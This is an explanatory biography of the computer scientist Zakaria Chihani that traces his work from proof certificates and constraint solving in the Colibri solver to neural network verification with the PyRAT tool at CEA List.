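# Zakaria Chihani: from proof theory to neural network verification at CEA List

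## Doctoral work on proof certificates, to 2015

Zakaria Chihani is a French computer scientist who works on how to show that software, including software built on neural networks, does what it should. His doctorate was in proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. It dealt with how one program can check a proof found by another, a narrower problem than his later work. In 2015 he joined CEA List, the digital-systems institute of France's atomic and alternative energy commission.

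Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The requirement, called the specification, has to be exact enough to allow a proof. For a sorting routine, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input.

Proofs of this kind are long and tedious, so engineers leave much of the work to automated provers, programs that search for a proof of a given formula. Provers are large and full of heuristics, their developers keep changing them, and a bug can make a prover accept a false formula as a theorem. This risk is the reason for the interest in proof checkers. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a checker can be small enough for people to read in full or rewrite from scratch. The prover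 records its evidence in a proof certificate for the checker to verify, so anyone who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the prover.

In practice, one prover can seldom use another's proofs. Chihani, Miller and Renaud attributed this partly to format in *Foundational proof certificates in first-order logic* (2013). Some provers output a script of commands, some a list of derived clauses, and some a typed term, and a checker for one of these formats cannot check the others. Engineers had built bridges between particular pairs of provers. In *A semantic framework for proof evidence* (2016), the journal version of the same work, they pointed out that a new release of either prover can break such a bridge.

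### The ProofCert project

Dale Miller, a logician at Inria (France's national institute for computing research) and École polytechnique, held a European Research Council grant from 2012 to 2016 for ProofCert, a project on this problem. According to the project's web page, Chihani began his doctorate in September 2012 and defended it on 2 November 2015. Miller supervised him in Inria's Parsifal team at Saclay, and Chihani was registered at École polytechnique. His thesis was titled "Certification of First-order proofs in classical and intuitionistic logics". First-order logic can make statements about all objects or some object, but not about all or some properties. Classical logic accepts "p or not p" for every statement p, while intuitionistic logic accepts an "or" statement only given a proof of one side.

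The thesis built on older theory. Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent calculus in the 1930s, Jean-Marc Andreoli added focusing in 1992, Chuck Liang and Miller adapted focusing to classical and intuitionistic logic in 2009, and Miller published a proposal for general-purpose proof certificates in 2011. Chihani and his co-authors turned that proposal into definitions that a machine could run. Fabien Renaud, who arrived as a postdoctoral researcher in the same month as Chihani, co-wrote the early papers.

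### Forced steps and choices

A foundational proof certificate consists of the evidence and a short formal definition of the format it is written in. The definition specifies how evidence in that format expands into a proof in a single low-level system, the sequent calculus, much as a program in a high-level language is translated into machine instructions. The kernel, the program that implements this system, is the same for every format.

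In its one-sided version, the sequent calculus works on lists of formulas. A list is provable when at least one of its formulas must be true, whatever the truth of the atomic statements in it. Each rule gives simpler lists whose proofs would be enough to prove the list below the line. A checker reads the rules from the bottom up: it starts with the theorem and breaks it down until every remaining list can be closed, typically because it contains some atomic statement together with its negation. For "or" there are two perfectly good rules:

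$$\frac{\vdash \Gamma, A, B}{\vdash \Gamma, A \lor^{-} B} \qquad\qquad \frac{\vdash \Gamma, A_i}{\vdash \Gamma, A_1 \lor^{+} A_2}\quad i \in \{1,2\}$$

The rule on the left keeps both halves of the "or". It is invertible, meaning that the upper list is provable whenever the lower one is, so a checker can apply it at once and never have to undo it. The rule on the right keeps only one half, and the attempt fails if that is the wrong half. The minus and plus signs, called polarities, determine which rule applies to each occurrence of "or". They don't affect whether a formula is a theorem, but they can greatly change what its proofs look like.

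Gentzen's original rules allow these steps in almost any order, which makes proofs chaotic. Focusing imposes an order. The kernel first carries out all the forced, invertible steps and stores any formula that will need a choice. When no forced step remains, it takes one formula, called the focus, out of storage. It works on that formula alone, making one choice after another, until the branch closes or it reaches an invertible connective, at which point the forced steps resume.

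Outside information therefore matters only at the choices, and the certificate supplies it. Whoever defines a certificate format writes two kinds of small program, called "experts" and "clerks". *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, a 2013 workshop abstract by Chihani, Miller and Renaud, explains them by comparison with an accounting office, where experts search through the documents and clerks file them. The expert programs read the certificate and return which half of an "or" to keep, which object to use as the witness for a "there exists", which stored formula to focus on, or which lemma to introduce. The clerk programs run during the forced steps, track the progress of the check, and give each stored formula an index so that an expert can refer to it later.

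The kernel, clerks and experts are all written in λProlog, a logic programming language. A program in such a language is a set of logical rules, and running it means searching for a derivation from them, so each rule of the sequent calculus becomes one clause of a few lines. λProlog also provides backtracking (returning to the last choice after a failure and trying another option) and unification (finding values for variables that make two expressions equal), so an expert need not give a complete answer. If the certificate leaves out a witness, the kernel can look for one.

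### A small example

If the formula "q or (p or not p)" has a plus on the outer "or" and a minus on the inner one, its certificate contains a single entry, "right".

1. The outer "or" requires a choice, so the kernel stores the whole formula.
2. No forced step remains. The kernel focuses on the stored formula, the only one there is.
3. The expert reads "right" from the certificate. The kernel drops q and keeps "p or not p".
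4. The inner "or" is invertible, so the focus ends. The kernel splits the formula into p and "not p" and stores both.
5. The kernel focuses on p, finds "not p" in storage, and closes the proof.

At the last step the kernel could also have focused on the original formula again, but there are so few candidates that it can find the right one by search, so the certificate does not need to specify it. If the entry had been "left", the kernel would have reached q with no "not q" in storage, and the check would have failed even though the formula is a theorem.

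The journal version has an example where choices in the certificate save the kernel much more work. The formula is "(not p or C) or p", where C can be a formula of any size. If every "or" and "and" is treated as invertible, the certificate can be empty, but the kernel has to break C down, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the size of C. If each "or" instead requires a choice of side, a certificate with three entries is enough. "Left, left" leads to "not p", which the kernel stores before starting again from the whole formula. "Right" then leads to p, so the kernel never has to break C down.

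### Why a false theorem cannot pass

The rule for the choosing "or", as the kernel actually runs it, looks like this:

$$\frac{\Xi' \vdash \Gamma \Downarrow A_i \qquad \lor_e(\Xi, \Xi', i)}{\Xi \vdash \Gamma \Downarrow A_1 \lor^{+} A_2}$$

Here Ξ is the certificate, Ξ′ is what remains of it after this step, the arrow marks the formula under focus, and the extra condition ∨ₑ is the call to the expert, which returns i. Deleting the certificates and the expert's condition leaves the ordinary rule, and the same is true of every other rule in the system. A successful check is therefore always an ordinary proof with annotations, which can rule out steps but never add them. For the formula "q or p", which is not a theorem, "left" fails because "not q" is missing, "right" fails because "not p" is missing, and no certificate allows a third choice.

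This guarantee holds even if somebody writes the clerks and experts badly or maliciously. It is the best feature of the design, since the number of formats will grow and nobody wants to audit each one. But it is conditional, and in the workshop abstract Chihani and colleagues listed what a user must still trust: that the underlying calculus is correct, that the kernel's code matches it, and that Teyjus, the implementation of λProlog they used, works properly, along with the compilers and hardware beneath it.

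The guarantee also covers only the theorem, not whether the certificate follows its format correctly. Chihani and colleagues gave an example from resolution, a proof method that combines two clauses to obtain a third. Their checker accepts a step whose third clause has an unnecessary part, because that clause still follows from the other two, even though the step does not fit the textbook definition of resolution.

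### Formats and tests

Chihani presented the 2013 paper at CADE, a conference on automated deduction. It sets out the framework and three formats for classical logic. In the first, the certificate is a single constant, and the kernel decides a propositional formula by brute force, in exponential time. The second covers matings, sets of pairs that each match an atomic statement with its negation, chosen so that every clause of the formula contains at least one pair. The third, resolution, matters most for real provers. A resolution prover assumes the negation of the statement to be proved, writes it as clauses, and combines clauses until it reaches the empty clause, a contradiction. Its certificate is a list of clauses and a list of triples (i, j, k), where each triple stands for the claim that clause k follows from clauses i and j. The experts turn every triple into a lemma, and the kernel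 proves each lemma with a short search, because it never needs to focus more than three times along a branch. The paper also reports definitions for natural deduction, a style of proof common in intuitionistic logic, on the same kernel. It contains no experiment on the output of an existing prover.

Equations needed separate treatment because a proof about equality is usually a chain of replacements, not a tree of logical steps. In *Proof Certificates for Equality Reasoning* (2015), Chihani and Miller defined certificates with several levels of detail. A certificate can give the exact place of each replacement, only the rules used, or only an upper bound on the number of steps. One example used Yoshihito Toyama's rewriting system, with the rules h(n, m, x) → h(x, x, x), g(x, y) → x and g(x, y) → y. Given only the rules and a bound of three steps, their checker found the chain that leads from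 h(g(n, m), g(n, m), g(n, m)) back to itself. They also outlined how to handle paramodulation, which extends resolution to equations. They ran all of this on small, hand-made queries.

Chihani built the proof certifier Checkers with Tomer Libal and Giselle Reis, who had joined the project as an engineer and a postdoctoral researcher. Its kernel is about a hundred lines long. *The Proof Certifier Checkers* (Chihani, Libal and Reis, 2015) reports a test on proofs from E-prover, a leading automated prover. E-prover attempted 755 problems about equations from TPTP, a standard problem library, and solved 639 of them within ten minutes each. Checkers could read ten of the resulting proofs and certified all ten.

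Most of the rest, 590 proofs, failed because E-prover had combined several inferences into one line without writing down the clauses in between. The checker would have had to search for those clauses, possibly without end, which would have made it a prover itself. Another 39 proofs used kinds of inference that Checkers did not yet support. The authors thought it reasonable to require complete proofs, and E-prover's main developer told them that he planned to output the intermediate steps.

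That is a fair answer as far as the design goes, but ten proofs out of 639 is under two per cent. The test showed that the idea can work on a real prover's output, but also that in 2015 it mostly did not. Chihani and his co-authors also wanted to test Checkers on wrong proofs by E-prover but could not find any, so the claim that bad proofs fail rests on the argument about the rules and not on this experiment. Checkers also did not check E-prover's first step, the conversion of the problem into clauses.

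The journal version appeared in 2017, according to *Zakaria Chihani*, his entry in the dblp computer science bibliography. In it, Chihani and colleagues simplified the foundations by replacing the 2013 kernel's single large calculus, which mixed classical, intuitionistic and linear logic, with one calculus for classical logic and one for intuitionistic logic. They also showed how to run classical certificates on the intuitionistic kernel, so that a user need trust only one kernel. They added Frege proofs, the textbook kind in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. They partly answered the worry about improper certificates with formats in which a step passes only if it uses exactly the earlier lines it cites. A λProlog checker validated all the examples in the article. They called it a reference checker and thought it unlikely that one checker could handle every conceivable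 format efficiently.

### Limits, and the 2017 paper

All of this concerns first-order logic. The doctoral work left higher-order logic and induction to others in the project, though many proofs about programs need induction, which carries a property from each step to the next. Dedukti, a competing checker also meant for proofs of many origins, translates everything into one language. By the time of the journal version, several established systems, including Coq and HOL, could already produce proofs for it. Chihani, Libal and Reis objected that Dedukti's soundness depends on the translation, and that its kernel has about 1,500 lines while theirs has a hundred. That comparison somewhat favors Checkers, because its hundred lines rely on the search and unification inside λProlog, which are themselves complicated software.

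A certificate that omits details is easy for a prover to write, but the checker has to reconstruct what is missing, which takes time. Chihani worked on this problem after moving to CEA List, in *Translating between implicit and explicit versions of proof* (2017), written with Miller and Roberto Blanco, another of Miller's doctoral students. Their method checks two certificates for the same theorem together, one with details missing and one in a format that has room for them. As the kernel finds each missing detail, it adds it to the fuller certificate. The paper calls this process elaboration, and the reverse process, which removes details, distillation.

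If the theorem is a long "or" of atomic statements and negated ones, a sparse certificate records only that two of them contradict each other, and a checker has to search for the pair. After elaboration, the certificate gives the two positions, and a much simpler program can confirm them without any search. Blanco and colleagues wrote such a program in OCaml, a general-purpose language, so the final verdict no longer depends on λProlog. If the λProlog kernel makes an error during elaboration, the simple checker should reject the result. The search still has to be done once, and the elaborated certificate may be far larger than the original. Elaboration doesn't help with proofs like most of E-prover's, where the first search might never finish.

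## Postdoctoral work on constraint solving at CEA List, 2015 to 2017

At CEA List, Chihani joined the Software Safety and Security Laboratory (LSL), which builds tools that find errors in programs or prove there are none. The laboratory is best known for Frama-C, a platform for analysing programs in C, the language of much embedded software. In slides on constraint programming at CEA, Chihani's new colleague Bardin counted about 60 full-time formal methods researchers across three laboratories and listed Frama-C among their industrial successes.

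Chihani joined CEA List as a postdoctoral researcher on Soprano, a project to build better solvers for verification tools. François Bobot of CEA coordinated the project, and the French national research agency, ANR, gave it €869,483 for 42 months from September 2014. The other partners were the University of Paris-Sud, Inria's Rennes centre and two companies: OCamlPro, which develops a solver, and AdaCore, which sells tools for the Ada programming language. Bobot wrote in the project summary, ANR's *Novel Automatic Solver for Program Analysis*, that existing solvers were weak on floating-point numbers, hard to extend and poor at producing concrete solutions.

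Constraint solving differs from checking finished proofs, the subject of his doctorate. A constraint solver is given only a set of logical or arithmetic conditions, and has to find values that satisfy them or show that there are none. For instance, to check that a function never divides by zero, a verification tool uses the solver to look for an input that makes the divisor zero. If there is one, the programmer can use it to reproduce the bug, and if there is none, the function never divides by zero.

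### Numbers as the machine stores them

A bit-vector is a fixed-length row of bits, which is how a processor stores a whole number. Its arithmetic wraps around, so with 4 bits, 15 + 1 gives 0. Programs can also shift a bit-vector or combine two of them bit by bit.

Most bit-vector solvers are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which check whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and other data can be true. They turn each bit into a separate true-or-false variable and pass the result to a solver for pure logic. This technique, called bit-blasting, benefits from decades of work on logic solvers, but it obscures the arithmetic because even x < y becomes many statements about single bits.

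Constraint programming treats each number as a single variable rather than splitting it into bits. The solver gives every variable a domain, a description of the values it can still take, and uses the conditions to remove impossible values, which is called propagation. When it can remove no more, it guesses, and it undoes the guess if a domain becomes empty. Chihani, Bruno Marre, Bobot and Sébastien Bardin applied this method to bit-vectors in *Sharpening Constraint Programming approaches for Bit-Vector Theory* (2017) and built the result into Colibri, CEA List's existing constraint solver. The full paper also appears in AFPC's *Actes des Treizièmes Journées Francophones de la Programmation par Contraintes* (2017), the proceedings of a French-language conference.

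Their solver keeps several domains for each number: its known bits, the ranges it can lie in, and its remainder on division. It also records how pairs of variables compare. Each of these can narrow the others. For example, if an unsigned 4-bit number is odd and at most 4, it can be at most 3, so its two highest bits must be 0.

1. "Odd" fixes the last bit, which gives ???1. "At most 4" gives the range 0 to 4.
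2. In binary, 0 and 4 are 0000 and 0100. Both start with 0, and so does everything between them, so the known bits become 0??1.
3. Only 1, 3, 5 and 7 fit that pattern. The solver moves each end of the range inward to the nearest fitting value, which gives 1 to 3.
4. In binary, 1 and 3 are 0001 and 0011, which share their first two bits. The known bits become 00?1, so the number is 1 or 3.

Neither domain can now narrow the other, and the solver has to guess the remaining bit.

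Bardin, Herrmann and Perroud had already proposed combining known bits with ranges in *An Alternative to SAT-Based Approaches for Bit-Vectors* (2010). In 2012, Laurent Michel and Pascal Van Hentenryck had shown how to store the known bits as a pair of ordinary integers, so that a few machine instructions can update them all. The 2017 paper credits both and makes the exchange between bits and ranges more precise. For a number between 48 and 52, the 2010 method could fix only the first two of eight bits, while the new one fixes the first five, 00110. The 2010 method also adjusted only the outermost ends of a set of ranges, while the new one can narrow the inner ranges too. If a number has the bit pattern 1??1??01, for example, the new method narrows an inner range from 158–206 to 177–189.

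Conditions on bits can also reveal an order between variables. One test in the paper has seven numbers in a circle, each smaller than the bitwise "and" of the next two. A bitwise "and" is never larger than either of its inputs, so each number must be smaller than the next, all the way round to the first, which is impossible. Colibri finds this contradiction without guessing. When it has to guess, it first tries values that simplify the arithmetic, such as 0, 1 or all ones, and then fixes the highest unknown bit and the two lowest together.

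### Comparison with other solvers

Chihani and his co-authors tested the solver on about 32,000 formulas from SMT-COMP, the annual competition of SMT solvers, allowing 60 seconds for each. It solved about 24,000, or 75 per cent, which they acknowledged would not have won the competition. They compared it more closely with five leading SMT solvers (Z3, Yices, MathSAT, CVC4 and Boolector). The table shows how many formulas each one solved, by the size of the largest bit-vector in the formula.

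| Largest bit-vector | Formulas | Colibri | Z3 | Yices | MathSAT | CVC4 | Boolector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 999 bits | 629 | 35 | 507 | 274 | 431 | 523 | 517 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 bits | 298 | 44 | 163 | 91 | 69 | 152 | 205 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 bits | 132 | 63 | 0 | 10 | 17 | 63 | 41 |

Of the three groups, Colibri tied for first place on the one with the largest bit-vectors and came last on the other two, by a wide margin on the smallest. Program variables usually have 64 bits or fewer, so this is a strength in a rare case. The results better support the authors' more modest claim that their method complements SMT solvers. All five rivals failed or took more than five seconds on 873 formulas, and Colibri solved 61 of these in under five seconds. It also did very well on a few formulas that the authors wrote, including an identity that mixes multiplication with bitwise operations.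 With 2,048-bit numbers, Colibri proved this identity in 0.23 seconds, most of which was startup time, while Yices needed 32 seconds and the other four solvers ran out of time.

The paper also measures the effect of the new exchanges between domains. Without the tighter link between bits and ranges, the solver solved half as many formulas in one family of about 400. On some other families, switching off the improvements made no difference.

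### Learning from failed guesses

The authors named one large handicap themselves: Colibri could not learn. When a guess leads to a contradiction, a modern logic solver works out which conditions caused it and adds a new condition that rules out the same failure later. This method, conflict-driven clause learning or CDCL, accounts for much of the power of SMT solvers, but it works on single bits. Chihani, Bobot and Bardin (2017), in *CDCL-inspired Word-level Learning for Bit-vector Constraint Solving*, designed a version for whole bit-vectors. One of their examples has 4-bit variables and six conditions:

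$$d = \bar{c} \mid x \qquad e = b \oplus f \qquad f = \bar{d} \,\&\, v$$
$$g = f \,\&\, a \qquad h = f \,\&\, a \qquad a = b \,\&\, c$$

A bar flips every bit, and |, & and ⊕ are bitwise "or", "and" and "exclusive or". The solver has already established that v is 1111, e is 0000, g starts with 00, h ends with 00 and c ends with 11. It then tries setting d to 0000. That makes f, b and c all 1111, so a, which is b & c, must also be 1111. But the condition on g requires a to start with 00, and the condition on h requires it to end with 00.

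Without learning, the solver might have to try up to fifteen other values of d. With it, the solver traces the contradiction back through the conditions and derives two new ones:

$$g \mid d \mid \bar{v} \mid e = 1111 \qquad\qquad h \mid d \mid \bar{v} \mid e \mid \bar{c} = 1111$$

In the first two positions g, v̄ and e are all 0, so d has to start with 11. The other new condition forces the last two bits in the same way. One failed guess has therefore shown that d is 1111. The new conditions follow from the original six and not from the guess, so they remain valid for the rest of the search.

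Because shifts connect different positions of the same variable, a condition learned from them may force nothing after the solver takes back its guess. The paper proposes letting the solver guess only some bits of such a variable at a time, and leaves efficient implementation for later. CEA does not seem to have adopted the idea in its own solvers, since Bobot, Ait-El-Hara and Junke (2026), in *colibri2*, describe Colibri's successor as working without learning.

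### Rounding

Programs store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and the processor rounds the result of each operation to fit. Some familiar laws of arithmetic therefore no longer hold. For example, in the usual 64-bit format, multiplying 0.1 by 10 gives exactly 1, but adding up ten copies of 0.1 gives slightly less than 1. *Real Behavior of Floating Point Numbers* (Marre, Bobot and Chihani, 2017), a paper for that year's SMT workshop, extended the approach of several cooperating domains to floating-point numbers.

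A case in the slides by Marre and colleagues shows why this matters for verification. A C function takes x and y between 0 and 1000 and returns

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}$$

In exact arithmetic, the result cannot exceed 1. To look for an exception, Colibri checks whether the computed square root can be smaller than x. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so this could happen only if adding y² left the rounded x² unchanged. The solver then checks whether the square root of the rounded x² can be smaller than x. Among numbers of ordinary size this is impossible, but it can happen when x is so small that x² lies in the range near zero where floating-point numbers have fewer significant digits. Colibri returns such an x as a counterexample. The authors corrected the function's specification by requiring x and y to be at least 0.0001.

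Colibri also numbers all floating-point values in order and records how many steps apart two variables are. Doubling a normal 64-bit number, for example, always moves it exactly 2⁵² steps. This reasoning avoids the computation that bit-blasting requires. Given eight numbers between 1 and 10, Colibri proved in about a third of a second, including start-up, that their product lies between 1 and 10⁸, while Z3 took 31 minutes. That example suits ranges perfectly, so it is weak evidence about typical formulas. AdaCore's 28 test problems are better evidence because they came from an industrial partner. Colibri solved 18 of them before Soprano and 25 by May 2017, according to the SOPRANO project's *Real Behavior of Floating Point Numbers* (2017), the slides of a talk by Bobot. Alt-Ergo, the solver of OCamlPro and Paris-Sud, went from 2 to 19.

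### Colibri before and after Chihani

Marre started Colibri in 2000 to generate test cases, and Bardin's slides list him and Benjamin Blanc as its main developers. *COLIBRI* (Marre, Blanc and colleagues, 2018) lists three CEA testing tools that use the solver, including PathCrawler, which tests C programs. The solver was fifteen years old when Chihani joined, and it already handled ranges, remainders and floating-point numbers. In the May 2017 talk, Bobot listed Marre under the floating-point part and Chihani under the part for bit-vectors and integers. This fits the author order on the papers, where Chihani is first on both bit-vector papers and last on the workshop paper about floating-point numbers.

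Colibri's competition record is mixed. SMT-COMP's *Competition-Wide Scoring for the Main Track* placed it last of 19 ranked solvers in July 2017, with a score of −42.42. A specialised solver cannot do well in a ranking across all kinds of formula, but that alone would leave its score near zero, and the ranking does not include a reason for the negative score. A year later Colibri won the division for floating-point formulas. SMT-COMP's *QF_FP (Main Track)* (2018) lists it as solving 40,224 of 40,300 formulas, two fewer than CVC4, but it still won because the competition's score is not a plain count of formulas solved.

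Colibri did less well on formulas that mix bit-vectors with floating-point numbers. Chihani and his co-authors had calculated that it would have won that category in 2016, but admitted that the category held very few formulas (there were eight). In 2018 the category had 17,215. Colibri solved 17,029 of them and the winner, CVC4, solved 17,211, according to SMT-COMP's *QF_BVFP (Main Track)*. Colibri also finished behind Z3, which ran outside the competition.

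Colibri has remained competitive on purely floating-point formulas, mainly because it is fast. In 2019 it came second, solving 196 of 248 formulas, and came first when each solver had only 24 seconds, according to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_FP division in the Single Query Track* (2019). CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* reports first prizes in three categories for 2024. By 2025 a newer solver, Bitwuzla, was ahead, solving 255 of 275 formulas to Colibri's 232, but Colibri again led at 24 seconds, according to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_FP logic in the Single Query Track* (2025).

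A faulty propagation rule could make Colibri discard a real solution and report a buggy program as safe. In July 2017 Marre, Bobot and Chihani listed "more confidence in the propagation and rewrite rules" as future work. Colibrics, one of Colibri's two descendants, addresses this problem. Colibri's home page describes it as a formally verified constraint programming engine for embedded systems. The other descendant, Colibri2, is a complete redesign in OCaml of the original, which runs in a dialect of Prolog. Bobot and colleagues cite Chihani's 2017 conference and workshop papers as descriptions of the original Colibri, but he did not co-write the description of Colibri2.

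Chihani was still listed as an author of Colibri's competition description in May 2023 (Marre, Blanc and colleagues, 2023, *COLIBRI*), but no longer in May 2026 (Marre, Vedrine and colleagues, 2026, *COLIBRI*). However, dblp lists no publications by him on constraint solving after 2017, and none on any subject from then until November 2019, when he co-authored work on neural networks. He continued to work with Bobot, including on CAISAR, a platform for verifying AI systems presented in 2022 (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022, *CAISAR*).

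## Leading the work on trustworthy AI, from the late 2010s to 2026

Chihani's first publication on neural networks was a November 2019 preprint about CAMUS, a framework for writing specifications using simulators. The preprint's first author was the doctoral student Julien Girard-Satabin. In an undated account, Chihani says that he started LSL's work on the safety of artificial intelligence and now leads it.

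Dated records of his work fit this account but don't give his title. Webikeo's *Vérification formelle de réseaux de neurones profonds* lists him as a speaker at a June 2020 tutorial with Girard-Satabin and Inria's Guillaume Charpiat. According to LRI's *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques* (2021), he co-supervised a thesis on that subject, defended in November 2021. That month he also began co-supervising Durand, whose doctorate at LSL ran until December 2025. His November 2023 slides, *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, presented the group's whole range of AI tools to the partners in a national project. His title in 2026 is uncertain.

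Chihani's work belongs to one laboratory at CEA List, which has about 1,000 employees. François Terrier took over CEA's strategic programme on AI in 2020, according to SIDO Lyon's *François Terrier*. Cédric Gouy-Pailler was head of CEA List's whole AI programme in August 2026, according to CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026).

The tools were mainly other people's work. In his 2023 slides, Chihani credits the verifier PyRAT to Serge Durand, Tristan Le Gall, Julien Lehmann, Augustin Lemesle and Jaouhar Slimi, the testing tool AIMOS to Lemesle and Aymeric Varasse, and the CAISAR platform to Michele Alberti, François Bobot, Girard-Satabin, Lemesle and Varasse. He co-authored papers on all three.

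### What there is to prove about a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, then applies a simple function to every sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

A verifier for C programs has to deal with loops and memory. A network of this kind has neither, but it may have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do.

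CEA List began developing PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) in 2019. CEA List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* describes it as adapting the principle behind Frama-C to Python. More precisely, PyRAT is a Python program that analyses the neural network itself, layer by layer.

For some networks, engineers can specify how the network should behave. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give an example from ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. If another aircraft is far away and much slower than the aircraft using the system, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. This requirement is already a mathematical statement because distance and speed are inputs to the network.

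With images, the requirement is much harder to write. No formula defines the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian. Verifiers therefore usually settle for robustness around one particular image x₀:

$$\|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\max_i N(x')_i = \arg\max_i N(x_0)_i$$

Here N is the network, and x′ is any image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. The network must give its highest score to the same class for both images. This is a modest requirement, since a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in x₀ and every x′ still satisfies it. It also covers only images close to x₀. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* says PyRAT can verify that a network recognises road signs in rain or low light. That is true only if somebody first describes rain as a set of allowed changes to the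 pixels, and a limit on how much each pixel can change is a crude description of rain.

### From input set to verdict

Finding the exact set of outputs for a set of inputs usually takes too much computation. Abstract interpretation computes a larger set that is certain to contain every possible output. If everything in the larger set meets the requirement, the network does too.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between 0 and 1. Two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, so it is always 0. The requirement is that the output stay between −0.1 and 0.1.

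PyRAT's simplest method keeps an interval for every number. Both neurons have the interval [0, 1]. Subtracting one from the other gives [−1, 1], because the intervals don't record that the two values come from the same x, so the method allows one to be 1 while the other is 0. The requirement might or might not hold, so the verdict is "unknown".

Zonotopes keep the connection by representing each number as a formula in shared symbols that can take any value between −1 and 1. The input becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. Since x is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so both neurons have the same formula. Their difference is exactly 0, which proves the requirement.

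If x can range from −1 to 1, the problem gets harder because ReLU now bends in the middle of the range. A zonotope can contain only straight-line formulas, so PyRAT replaces the bent function with a band around a sloping line. With x = ε₁, the first neuron becomes

$$y_1 = 0.5\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.25 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_2$$

where ε₂ covers the gap between the line and the real function. PyRAT does this separately for each neuron, so the other one gets its own new symbol, ε₃. The ε₁ terms still cancel, but 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃ remains, and it can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. This is better than the interval result but still too wide.

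When the answer is unknown, PyRAT splits the problem. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0, and for x between 0 and 1, both output x. The difference is 0 in each half, and the two proofs together cover the whole range.

This example splits the input, but PyRAT can also split on a ReLU, analysing the network once assuming the number entering that ReLU is negative and once assuming it is positive. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Splitting on ReLUs suits images better because one ReLU often depends on many inputs. Given unlimited time, this method would always produce a definite answer on a ReLU network.

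PyRAT also looks for counterexamples, because failing to prove a requirement doesn't show that it is false. It tries random inputs and adversarial attacks (searches for small input changes that mislead a network). It returns one of four results: true, false with a counterexample, unknown or timeout.

Rounding, which Chihani studied in some of his earlier work on Colibri, also matters here. PyRAT can round every bound outward so that its sets still contain the exact real-number results, but only on an ordinary processor. Large networks need a graphics processor, where PyRAT cannot control the rounding, so the strictest guarantee is unavailable for the networks that are hardest to analyse.

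### How far it gets

Technip Energies, an energy engineering company, worked with CEA List on a neural network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. The network has seven inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons, and it must meet four requirements. In tests by Lemesle and his co-authors, a single pass with zonotopes took 0.13 seconds but settled none of them, because at least 60 per cent of the ReLUs could be either active or inactive. Splitting the inputs proved all four in 95 seconds, and one of them required more than 10,000 separate analyses.

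PyRAT passed an exact encoding of the network to an optimisation solver, which proved all four in about six seconds. On the larger ACAS-Xu networks, the same approach proved only 22 of 186 requirements before time ran out. The table gives the best result on each problem among the methods tried.

| Network | Input | Requirements | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
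| Mooring lines | 7 numbers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS-Xu | 5 numbers | 186 | 138 | 47 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

The image classifier has 2.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards, yet PyRAT left more than half of its requirements undecided. Training methods that make networks easier to verify can improve such results considerably. In another project, researchers used these methods to train classifiers for 224 × 224 images. The classifiers were 95 per cent accurate, and Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT proved robustness to small changes for more than 90 per cent of the test images.

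Airbus applied PyRAT to collision-avoidance networks that run mostly on whole-number arithmetic. It designed a hybrid system that relies on the network only where PyRAT has verified it, so even a partial proof is useful.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, compares PyRAT with other tools. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and the organisers scale the results so that every group of problems counts equally. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024, the year covered in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). It was third of seven tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and third of thirteen in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks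 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team now based at the University of Illinois, won every one of these years. In 2024 PyRAT ran out of time on about 500 more problems than α,β-CROWN, and on some 400 of them the requirement was true. Lemesle and his co-authors put this down to weak splitting on problems with many inputs, and found that PyRAT did particularly well on those with few. The tool that took second place from it in 2025, NeuralSAT, learns from contradictions in the style of CDCL, the method Chihani had tried to bring to bit-vectors in 2017.

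CEA List also won a French defence challenge on AI safety with PyRAT in April 2025. It was one of two winners from more than a dozen applicants, according to ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*.

### Verdicts without certificates

Anyone can check a "false" result from PyRAT by running the counterexample through the network, but users have to trust PyRAT when it returns "true". Lemesle and his co-authors describe no proof certificate that an independent checker could verify. PyRAT can save its tree of splits, but that shows only how it divided the problem, not why each piece is safe. CEA List does not mention certificates in its description of CAISAR either.

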